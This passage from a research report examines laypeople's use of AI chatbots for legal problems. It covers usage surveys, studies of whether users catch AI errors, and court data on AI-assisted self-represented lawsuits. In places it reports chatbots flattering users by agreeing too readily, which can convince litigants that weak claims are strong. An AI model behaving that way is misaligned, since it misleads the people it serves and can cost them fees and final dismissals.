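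The table overstates the typical difference between a lawyer and a layperson, because the researchers deliberately removed the decisive facts. In their pilot, 56% of the lay messages contained both key details, and 21% of the law students' messages lacked at least one. The table also compares models from about the same time, so it cannot directly show what happens as models improve.

DLawBench gives some evidence on that from three successive OpenAI models. The legal reasoning score rose from 0.499 for GPT-5.2 to 0.546 for GPT-5.4 and 0.562 for GPT-5.5, even though every model had to get the facts from a client. This suggests that models are also improving for people who don't supply complete facts. However, the newer models were little better at finding out what clients had left out. The score for asking the right follow-up questions went from 0.563 to 0.537 and then 0.576.

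Better models will probably help laypeople, and may help lawyers more. A larger gain for lawyers would make little difference in an uncontested case, but it would matter to a defendant whose opponent has a lawyer using the same model.

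## Who relies on AI for legal help and whether they can spot its mistakes

People who fear that AI errors fall hardest on vulnerable people assume that those least able to notice errors also rely on chatbots the most. That assumption could be wrong, because people with few resources might use chatbots less than others do or catch more mistakes than their lack of training suggests.

### Who uses chatbots for legal problems

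JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab produced the first large survey of people's actual use of AI for legal help. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* covers 3,287 people surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of them (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it.

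Younger people were much more likely to have used a chatbot. Among people with a recent dispute, 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds had done so, compared with 10% of 55- to 64-year-olds, although disputes were about equally common at every age. Chatbot users were also more likely than other people to be male and to have a job.

Chatbot users also drew on more sources of help, such as family, search engines and government websites, averaging 3.7 compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Even if the chatbot counts as one of the 3.7, they used an average of 2.7 others. Only 6% of chatbot users, or about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than others to have contacted a legal helpline or Citizens Advice, a free advice charity, but less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Some may have chosen the chatbot over a solicitor, while others may have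 used it because they could not afford one.

People who consult several sources may not use them to check the chatbot. Someone might ask a sister whether to complain, but ask only the chatbot about the deadline. Still, most of these users had another source they could consult if they doubted an answer.

Seventy-seven of them shared their conversations, which covered faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions, dismissals and court procedure. In many, the user could judge the result fairly well. People often pasted in a letter they had written and asked for better wording, so they could check whether the new version still had the facts right. Answers to other requests were much harder to judge. One person described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view of it. Others asked whether their own solicitor had behaved properly, and a wrong answer could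 turn a client against a competent lawyer.

The survey covers all kinds of disputes, including complaints about faulty appliances, most of which never reach a court. Just over half of the people who answered the Canadian support group's intake survey had used AI on their case. One group's clients are too narrow a sample to establish a general rate, but AI use is probably much more common among people already running a case alone than among everyone with a legal problem. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, found that 21% of more than 900 participants had used a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of those users considered the advice credible and acted on it.

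General chatbot use rises with income. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. Use fell with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those 65 and over. A 2025 Pew survey found that about half of adults with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with about a fifth of those with no more than a high school education. A law firm's poll on Stacker suggests a similar income divide for legal questions, since 29% of people earning under $50,000 would not trust AI with any legal task, compared with 8% of those earning $150,000 or more.

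People with less money and less education are less likely to use chatbots, so the simple version of the assumption is wrong for the population as a whole. It may still be right for people in court, because a tenant facing eviction has far more reason to ask a chatbot about the law than a wealthier person with no dispute. These surveys also did not measure how closely users followed the answers they got.

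### People who have neither AI nor other help

Some people with legal problems get no help from a lawyer, an adviser or a chatbot. About 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem receive no professional support, according to research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators there. Today's Wills and Probate covers the research in *Regulation and standards not designed with AI in mind*. In the United States, the Legal Services Corporation found that low-income people got no help or not enough for 92% of their civil legal problems. Neither figure measures how many of these people had tried a chatbot.

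Non-users mostly avoid chatbots by choice. In the Pew survey, six in ten of them gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. But 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults, as had 30% of people 65 and over. Distrusting a chatbot's accuracy is sensible and protects people from its errors, but someone with no other source of help also misses its correct answers, including a deadline it would probably have mentioned.

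JUSTICE suggests that the gap in access to justice may be widening for women, older people and the unemployed. It recruited its survey sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but it could not include anyone who is offline, so the survey probably understates the problem.

Some people who avoid chatbots still read legal information written by AI. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. A tenant who searches for an eviction deadline and acts on the summary would not count as a chatbot user, and may be less alert to mistakes than someone who knowingly asked a chatbot.

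Experts interviewed for *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), a report for the Legal Services Board, warned of a two-tier system in which poorer people depend on automated advice while richer people keep their access to lawyers. The usage figures suggest a third group below both tiers. In the report's survey of 1,000 members of the public, younger and more digitally confident people were more optimistic about legal AI, while older and less confident people put more weight on regulation. Confidence may explain why people use a chatbot, but it does not mean they can tell when its answer is wrong.

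### Recognising AI text is different from spotting an error

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on how laypeople judge AI legal advice. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real posts to a British legal forum, and got one short answer to each from GPT-4o and one from a UK lawyer. In the first experiment, 100 people read nine GPT-4o answers and nine lawyer answers, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

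Half of the participants did not know who had written the answers. On average, they rated the AI's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. The other half saw a label naming the source and rated the AI's advice 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, a difference small enough to be chance. The labels therefore seem to have raised the lawyers' ratings more than they lowered the AI's. When the researchers repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people, the AI's advice again received the higher average rating, 7.08 to 6.82.

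These differences are small on a nine-point scale, and participants did not have to act on the advice. The more important result is that they felt fairly confident about acting on both kinds of advice, which they had no way to check.

In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer or an AI. Their average score was 0.59, which means a typical participant had a 59% chance of correctly ranking a randomly chosen pair of answers, one from a lawyer and one from an AI. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect judgement 100%.

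That score measures how well people recognise AI text, a skill of little use to chatbot users, who already know where their answers came from. A participant could have identified which of the 18 answers were written by AI without knowing whether any of them was legally correct. Schneiders and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the advice, so the experiments cannot show whether people preferred wrong answers to right ones.

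One question came from someone whose council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. GPT-4o cited two Acts of Parliament and advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the building is listed or in a protected area. The two answers would lead to different decisions, and each participant saw only one of them.

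### How many errors people notice

Experiments that plant errors come closer to measuring verification ability, d in the formula for the net value of AI. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), 398 people judged passages of AI text, some of them flawed. Those using a standard chatbot found the flaw and correctly identified its type in 38% of the flawed passages. They correctly identified the type of 78% of the flaws they found, which implies that they found about 49% of all the flaws.

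*Is That Clear?* (2026) similarly reports that participants said they had noticed the specific error in 50% of the faulty answers but named it when asking for changes in only 38%. When they only suspected that something was wrong, their rate of agreement with the text was still 90%. A litigant who feels uneasy about a paragraph but cannot say why may well file it anyway.

In the same experiment, chatbots that ask about missing facts showed a possible drawback. Participants whose chatbot first asked them clarifying questions reported only 23% of the errors connected with those questions, compared with 37% of other errors. People may assume that a chatbot has correctly handled anything it asked about.

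If litigants noticed half of all errors, the litigant in the earlier example would lose 2.0 per use to errors instead of 3.2. But half is probably too optimistic for court papers, where the error may be a defence the chatbot never mentioned. People asked to review text in an experiment may also read it more critically than a litigant who is relieved to finally have an answer.

No study seems to have directly compared lawyers and laypeople on the same faulty legal advice, so the gap between 0.9 for the lawyer and 0.2 for the litigant in the earlier example is still an assumption. Some lawyers have filed invented citations, which shows that knowing the law is not enough to catch mistakes without looking things up.

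Ordinary users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could usually tell when ChatGPT was wrong about a subject they knew. On unfamiliar subjects, some judged by whether the wording seemed odd. They may have overestimated how often they noticed mistakes, because people can only remember the ones they caught.

Experience with chatbots does not seem to make up for missing knowledge. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Digitally literate and sceptical people did better. Trusting the chatbot helped when it was right, so distrusting every answer can also lead to mistakes. The young and confident people who use chatbots most for legal problems may therefore be no better protected than anyone else, unless they know when to be suspicious.

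Law students fall between laypeople and lawyers. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about their habits but did not test whether they notice errors. 79% reported coming across a fabricated citation at least occasionally. Students who had seen several rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one.

The researchers suggest that students start checking after a bad experience. It is just as plausible that students who check more find more fakes, and some who reported none may have missed them. Just over half of the students checked only "sometimes", although 82% knew that giving an Indian court an invented case could put them in contempt. Knowing the risk was evidently not enough to make checking routine, even for people with access to legal training.

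### What Reddit users reported about checking

Owens and colleagues studied 153 first-person accounts of using AI on a real legal problem, posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. About 17% of the posters described checking the AI's output themselves, by consulting another model, an authoritative source or a professional. Fifteen of the 153 had compared several models, and one described making them "argue with each other". Separately, in 30 of the discussions, people asked other Reddit users about the AI's advice while there was still time to change course.

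Most accounts mentioned no check, but the people who wrote them may still have made one. Someone celebrating the return of a deposit might not mention reading the statute or calling a friend who works in housing. Owens and colleagues therefore treat the 17% as a minimum. It is a minimum only for attempted checks, because asking a second chatbot counts even if both were wrong. The data also exclude people who rely on AI and tell nobody about it.

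The responses people received depended heavily on where they posted. Owens and colleagues collected 5,341 reactions, 4,993 of them from people rather than bots, moderators or spammers. Posts in AI product forums, such as the one for ChatGPT, drew an average of 38.4 reactions, compared with 2.5 in legal forums. But 66% of the human comments in the legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the AI product forums, where a third were off topic.

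| | Legal forums | Technology forums |
|---|---|---|
| Average reactions per post | 2.5 | 38.4 |
| Comments discussing the substance | 65.9% | 11.3% |
| Supportive comments | 1.5% | 12.3% |
| Sceptical comments | 9.7% | 8.5% |

A worried litigant who posts in a ChatGPT forum may get plenty of encouragement but very little information about the law. Substantive comments in legal forums may still be wrong. The averages also make both kinds of forum look better than they are, because the 20 most discussed posts attracted more than four-fifths of all reactions. The percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the comments by attitude.

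Among accounts with a clear outcome, posters reported good outcomes more often than bad ones, by about 20 to 1. But people like to share their victories, and a debtor who never learned that the debt was too old to enforce would have no complaint to post.

### Why polished advice earns trust

People who cannot judge the law in an answer have to rely on other cues, most obviously its wording. In the accounts Owens and colleagues studied, people mostly acted on advice because it reassured them and read like a lawyer's work.

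The answers in the experiments by Schneiders and colleagues fit this explanation. GPT-4o's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, but GPT-4o's scored as harder to read on a standard measure based on word and sentence length. The researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, though they did not test this. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge, because they can lose their reputation or be sued over bad advice, while a chatbot often seems more certain than it should.

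Good writing also makes AI errors harder for many people to notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had come across AI errors said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Users can catch an answer that rambles or contradicts itself this way, but not a well-organised paragraph that applies the wrong state's time limit.

Models can explain a law incorrectly even when they have the right text. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) tested how well they explain Vietnamese legislation in simpler language. The models often illustrated a correct statute with an incorrect example, and their fluent prose hid the mistake. A layperson may understand only the example, and so act on it.

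Even experts can get a false first impression of AI-written legal text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models write judgments for the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Board of Appeal. The judgments initially looked legally sound to the exam's jury, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and some of the laws cited did not exist. Laypeople often have only that first impression to go on, while an expert can correct it by reading further.

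People may not feel that something is wrong when they read false information from AI. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI text with some false details. The signals for false and true words differed only when the reader correctly recognised the falsehood. The researchers suggest that fluent, plausible text dampens the brain's usual response to a conflict. The finding is tentative because the study had so few participants, but it gives little support to the advice to trust one's instincts.

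People may also trust a chatbot too much because it agrees with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a chatbot that tended to agree with its users misled beginners in problem-solving tasks, and most did not realise that this tendency was affecting its answers. Many of those who noticed a difference between this chatbot and a less agreeable one attributed it to their own knowledge or how they had phrased their questions. A litigant who is told that their argument is strong could likewise believe this is because they explained it well.

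Some users want comfort as well as legal help. In the conversations that JUSTICE collected, people told chatbots that they were frightened of court or felt "lost and powerless", and 18 of the Reddit accounts describe AI as emotional support. This support can be valuable if it keeps someone from abandoning a case. It could also make them less likely to question the AI's advice, although Owens and colleagues could not tell whether it did.

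Getting a good result with a chatbot's help can make people trust it more, even if it got the law wrong. One Reddit user reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a legal-looking letter, but the landlord may not have checked whether the law in it was right. An opponent with a lawyer is more likely to check. People reported a good outcome in half of their disputes against individuals without a lawyer, and in about a quarter of those against individuals who had one. These groups are small, the results are self-reported, and lawyers also make opponents harder to beat for other reasons. Still, a user who has won once with a chatbot's letter may be overconfident when the next dispute reaches court.

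Advertising seems to matter less. In *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?*, participants who saw a claim about GPT-4's bar exam performance did not trust its legal advice significantly more than participants who were not shown the claim.

### Checks a layperson can make alone

Guidance for self-represented litigants, such as the advice Thomson Reuters reports from a webinar with the National Center for State Courts, is to check AI output against official court rules and resources. This works best for facts that courts publish, such as addresses, fees, forms and many deadlines. One Reddit user nearly failed to serve a defendant because of an invented court address, an error that checking the court's website would have caught. But litigants must first find the right court's site, and a general page may not mention an exception that applies to their case.

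Most people can also look up every cited case and statute, provided they open the source rather than stopping at the search result. It takes seconds to search the document for a quoted phrase or to check a number, such as the days allowed for a response, against the section cited for it. If the phrase or number is missing, the user should not rely on that part of the answer, even if they cannot work out the correct version.

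Asking a second chatbot is quick, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears. If each was wrong on 20% of questions and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 4%. But their errors overlap, because they learn from much of the same text. In the test by John and colleagues, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI all did worst on the same amended Indian statute. Disagreement is more useful, because the user then knows which point to look up.

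Asking a chatbot how sure it is may mislead users. In the same test, Meta AI rated its confidence at nine or ten out of ten on every wrong answer, so a user who relied on those ratings would have caught none of its mistakes.

Omissions need a different check, because the user has no sentence to look up. One option is to start a new conversation, describe the dispute from the opponent's side and ask for the best reply to the draft. This keeps the chatbot's tendency to agree with users from favouring the litigant, and it may bring out a weakness or a missing document. Another is to ask which further facts could change the answer. A debtor who learns that the date of the last payment matters can then supply it. Either question may fail if the model has the law wrong, so anything new also needs to be checked against an official source.

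A layperson working alone is much less able to check AI answers to questions of judgement. For example, a borrower can confirm that a payment plan is lawful, that the instalments add up and that the court will accept the form, but not that signing the plan is wise.

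## What happened to AI-assisted lawsuits filed without lawyers

Whether to sue is another question of judgement that a layperson cannot easily check. Since chatbots spread, many more Americans have sued in federal court without a lawyer. AI does not seem to have made these plaintiffs more likely to succeed. But because there are more of them, the number who settle and the number whose cases are dismissed have both about doubled.

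### Who is suing

Shah and Levy found that the self-represented share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, was still near its long-run average of 11% in fiscal year 2023, which ended ten months after ChatGPT's release. The share rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of self-represented cases grew from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in 2025.

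Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) found no statistically significant jump in the share when ChatGPT came out, but the share, which had been almost flat, began to climb by about three percentage points a year. A gradual climb is what one would expect if people slowly learned what chatbots could do.

Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. These figures don't show chatbots helping more defendants respond instead of losing by default. But they cover only federal courts, and most debt and eviction cases are in state courts.

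Growth also varied by type of case. Shah and Levy sorted 86 types by how often people had represented themselves before ChatGPT. They called the types with the highest rates "simple", including civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the rest "complex", including patents and product liability. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group but barely changed in the complex one. The "simple" label has some basis, because the federal courts publish standard complaint forms for types that make up 63% of the simple group and none of the complex group. But people may also go without a lawyer for reasons other than simplicity, such as having too little at stake to pay for one.

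Vermont had the most extreme growth, from about 45 cases a year filed by self-represented people before 2022 to 1,121 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to order the government to decide their delayed applications. One widely shared Reddit guide recommended having Microsoft Copilot draft the request and then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. "I knew just AI wasn't enough," its author wrote. A lawyer could check each draft cheaply because the applicants had similar facts and wanted the same order.

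Some of the new self-represented plaintiffs may be people who would once have hired a lawyer. Shah and Levy found no overall fall in cases with lawyers, which suggests that many are new to the courts. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), which covers 89 federal districts, reports that represented cases were 3% lower in 2025 than in 2019 and self-represented cases were 62% higher, or roughly 6,000 fewer cases with lawyers and 16,000 more without. This decline leaves more room for switching than Shah and Levy's finding does, but even if every missing represented plaintiff had switched, most of the growth would have come from other plaintiffs.

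### How the cases ended

Many recent cases are still open, and those that have closed did so quickly. To compare recent cases fairly with those filed before AI became widely available, Shah and Levy counted only outcomes within 180 days of filing in both groups.

| Outcome for the self-represented party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
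| Loss | 19% | 13% |
| Win | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of the cases has not detectably changed. They had expected it to fall, because people with weak claims are more likely to sue when complaints become easy to draft.

Part of the fall in losses may come from the changing mix of litigants. Judges usually dismiss the case when a self-represented plaintiff fails early, but when a self-represented defendant fails, they enter a judgment against the defendant, which counts as a loss. Defendants made up a much smaller share of self-represented litigants by 2025, so losses could have fallen even if nobody's chances had improved. Dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% of outcomes to 76%.

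The percentages stayed stable, but the number of people affected rose sharply. Before AI, about 2,000 of the self-represented cases filed in a typical quarter ended within 180 days, including about 390 settlements and 1,200 dismissals. Of the cases filed in the second quarter of 2025, more than 4,000 ended that quickly, including over 900 settlements and 2,500 dismissals. That is about 510 more settlements and 1,300 more dismissals, or two to three extra dismissals for each extra settlement.

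The extra settlements are a gain if those people would otherwise have received nothing. Cohen-Sasson makes the same point about judgments, that more plaintiffs can win even if each one's chances stay the same. But the court data do not show what people received in settlements, and some may have accepted very little.

Plaintiffs whose cases fail lose the time they spent and, unless the court waived it, the $405 federal filing fee. If a plaintiff has a 23% chance of settling and almost no chance of winning, the average settlement would have to be worth about $1,760 to cover the fee alone. A dismissal can also be final, and then the plaintiff cannot bring the claim again, even with a lawyer. For someone with a good claim and a badly drafted complaint, that could be a much larger loss than the fee.

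These results cover only cases that ended within 180 days, a minority of the about 10,000 that self-represented people were filing each quarter in 2025. A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss may need a year or more to get a result, and the surviving cases are probably stronger than those that ended early. If AI helps people mainly by getting good claims past the first stage, it is too soon to see most of the benefit.

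### Complaints that look AI-written

Shah and Levy's outcome figures include all self-represented litigants, whether or not they used AI. Cohen-Sasson instead tried to identify the complaints written with AI. Cohen-Sasson's study covers 12,842 complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed in civil rights cases or under a range of other federal statutes, the two groups in which self-representation had grown most.

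Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint by how even its sentence lengths were, how many words it contained that AI models tend to overuse, and how varied its vocabulary was. AI text tends to score high on all three. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also passed this threshold, so the increase in the flagged share is more useful than the share itself. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

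Cohen-Sasson then compared flagged and unflagged complaints, all of them freely written and filed after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
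| Plaintiff had a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% |

The difference in dismissals is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13 percentage points, based on 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged cases that had ended. The win rates are based on far fewer cases, about three wins in 47 judgments for flagged complaints and 28 in 333 for unflagged ones, so the gap between them is very weak evidence of a real difference. Both rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because they exclude settlements and dismissals. Three wins is also under 1% of all the flagged cases that had ended.

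The flagged complaints contained more law but did worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are good at adding citations and legal language, while federal judges deciding whether to dismiss a complaint look for specific facts that make the claim plausible. A worker who alleges discrimination needs to say what the manager did, when, and how the manager treated other people. More citations will not make up for leaving out those facts, which the worker may be the only person to know.

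Another possible explanation is that AI leads people with weaker claims to sue. Someone who would once have given up at the sight of a blank complaint form can now finish a complaint in an evening, and a chatbot that agrees too readily may convince them that their claim is strong. Their case could fail even if the chatbot wrote the best possible complaint. Cohen-Sasson could not separate these explanations, so the higher dismissal rate does not measure the harm caused by AI errors.

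The court codes also do not show how often a drafting error was to blame, because most of the difference in dismissals was in a residual category, "other dismissal", which gives no reason. To find out, lawyers would have to read the judges' orders and decide whether a better complaint could have survived.

The flag is also a rough guide to who used AI. Some people naturally write in even sentences with a varied vocabulary, and others use a chatbot for research or to improve a draft without leaving an obvious trace. Mistakes of both kinds would usually make the difference between AI users and non-users look smaller than it is. But the style itself could also be linked to weak claims. If people who write long general arguments include fewer facts, for instance, the flagged complaints would have done worse even without AI.

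First-time plaintiffs were more common in the flagged group, which counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants are using AI to file more and more lawsuits. Plaintiffs counted as first-time if their names had not appeared earlier in the study's sample, so some may have sued before in other kinds of case.

Fee waivers, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, roughly indicate poverty. The small difference between the groups could be due to chance. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. But self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases in an average quarter than before, so more poor people are reaching federal court. The number of plaintiffs with waivers probably rose by about 30%, while the number without them rose by about 70%.

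### Why both findings can be true

The two studies' findings don't necessarily conflict, because they rest on different comparisons. Shah and Levy compared outcomes before and after AI arrived and found little change. Cohen-Sasson compared two groups of complaints within the later period and found that the AI-like ones did worse.

The flagged group is too small to change the overall dismissal rate much. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the 406 flagged cases and 53.6% of the 1,911 unflagged ones, or 54.9% overall. If the flagged cases had been dismissed at the same rate as the unflagged ones, the overall rate would have been only 1.3 points lower. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in quarterly court statistics. Shah and Levy did find slightly more dismissals after AI became available, though their figures cover all types of case and only the first 180 days.

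Plaintiffs who used AI may have brought different cases from those who didn't, as may be true of people with and without lawyers. AI could therefore have helped its users even if their cases did worse than others. Suppose that judges would have dismissed 65% of these plaintiffs' complaints if they had written them alone, and that a chatbot's help reduced this to 61%. Their dismissal rate would still be higher than the 54% for plaintiffs with stronger claims. It is also possible that AI hurt its users by turning sound claims into complaints that judges dismiss.

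In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says that more people are getting into court, but that it is unclear whether they are getting more justice, because self-represented litigants still very rarely win.

### Whether AI caused the increase

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group without it. They do not claim to have identified a causal effect, only that the increase is hard to explain without AI. In all but six states, self-represented people filed more cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a local cause, such as one court's new policy, is unlikely.

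They also looked for AI text directly by running 200 random federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 95% confidence interval for the 2026 figure runs from about 13% to 24%. The 18% is not an estimate of how many self-represented plaintiffs used AI, because the sample includes lawyers' complaints. It probably contains too many of them, since lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the documents in the archive it came from.

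Georgetown Law's reply to Shah and Levy offers two other explanations for the growth in self-representation, one of which is economic hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion at the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. This should have produced more self-represented defendants, but their number fell in federal court. Hardship could also lead people to sue, for example to stop a foreclosure, but the falling share of plaintiffs with fee waivers suggests that poverty was not the main cause.

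The reply also says that self-represented people rose from 10% to 14% of the federal caseload between 2008 and 2012, without AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. The choice of data may explain the disagreement, since the two federal databases Shah and Levy use put the share just before ChatGPT at about 11% and about 14%. If the earlier rise was real, a bad economy can move the share by several points, and AI may account for less of the recent growth than it seems to.

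The other explanation is that the federal government stopped enforcing some laws in 2025. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost most of its lawyers. People who might once have relied on these agencies may have sued on their own instead. The timing fits part of the growth, since self-represented cases rose by about 10,000 in the 2025 fiscal year. But they were already 36% above their long-run average in the year that ended in September 2024, before the administration changed.

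Georgetown Law's reply also criticises the use of AI detectors, which can wrongly flag writing by people who learned English as a second language and can miss reworded AI text. In Shah and Levy's study, Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI. This is weaker evidence about self-represented people writing in a second language, because the sample probably included few of them. If Pangram missed some AI text, the true share would be higher than 18%, which would strengthen Shah and Levy's case.

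AI probably caused a substantial part of the increase. The growth began after chatbots became widely available, came from people who choose to go to court, and was fastest in cases where drafting the complaint is much of the work. This evidence does not show how large AI's part was.

### State courts

In November 2026, Stanford researchers published the first attempt to measure AI text in state courts. They examined complaints from four courts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI.

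Signs of AI use rose most steeply in complaints filed by self-represented people. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with such signs rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, compared with about a third of lawyers' complaints in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

The researchers learned what AI-written legal documents look like from nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, since these filings almost certainly came from AI. They estimated how many new complaints were more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. People who check their citations may also edit AI text more heavily, so the method could miss some careful users. Stanford HAI describes the estimates as conservative.

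The study also supports some of Georgetown Law's doubts about detectors. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Figures such as Shah and Levy's 18% therefore depend heavily on the detector's settings, although their detector flagged almost no complaints from before 2023, which suggests that its settings were not far too sensitive.

If AI use is anywhere near as common among self-represented plaintiffs in federal court, many of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson did not flag were also written with AI help. The study would then have compared obvious AI text with a mixture of subtler AI text and unaided writing. Such comparisons will become less useful as AI use spreads, because the people who still write without it will be an unusual minority.

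Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who did not work on the study, told Focal News that signs of AI in a complaint are no indication of its quality. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, thinks AI could improve complaints by people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about arguments that cite real cases but are still unreliable.

It is less clear whether AI has brought more cases to state courts. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings there rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts said that court administrators do not know whether AI was responsible. Contract disputes include debt collection, so the increase may have little to do with self-represented people suing, and could even mean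 that more of them are being sued.

### Work for judges and opponents

Federal courts keep a docket for each case that lists everything that happens in it, including motions, responses and orders. Shah and Levy counted the entries in each case's first 180 days in the 54 districts with full records. Self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 produced 158% more entries per court than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from a rise in the number of cases. Almost all the growth in entries per case was in the simple group.

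Entries per case also rose 23% in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5. These cases outnumber self-represented ones by about five to one. If these averages held nationwide for a year, the increase in represented cases would add roughly 880,000 entries, compared with about 570,000 from the growth in self-represented litigation. This is a rough calculation from one quarter, but it supports Georgetown Law's objection to treating people without lawyers as the source of the strain on courts.

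Docket entries are an imperfect measure of work. A judge can sign a routine scheduling order in a minute but may need a day to work out what a confused complaint is claiming. Williams points out that AI can reduce the second task by making an incoherent filing readable. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even though there may be more of them. Self-represented cases are also taking no longer to finish than before the pandemic.

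Courts may not be able to keep up indefinitely. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, according to Shah and Levy. If the number of cases keeps growing, judges will have to spend less time on each one or let people wait longer. Either would hurt other self-represented litigants, including those who never used AI.

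Opponents bear costs too. Lawyers for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, describe a wave of lawsuits that contain fabricated citations and repeat arguments courts have already rejected (Lee, 2026, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*). In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, defence lawyers advise companies to assess such claims early to control costs. These lawyers are paid to defend the companies being sued, so their accounts show that the problem exists but are a poor guide to its size.

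Nearly half of the cases with flagged complaints ended before the defendant filed an answer, which limits the cost of each one. But a motion to dismiss comes before the answer, so the defendant may already have paid a lawyer to write that motion, and a judge may have had to read it. A company can treat this as a cost of doing business, but a small landlord or a former neighbour may not be able to, and could pay to settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more. The court statistics would count these settlements as successes.

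### People the court records miss

Whether a chatbot helped or harmed a plaintiff depends on what they would have done without it, which court records do not show. Someone who would have stayed out of court and someone who would have hired a lawyer both appear as self-represented.

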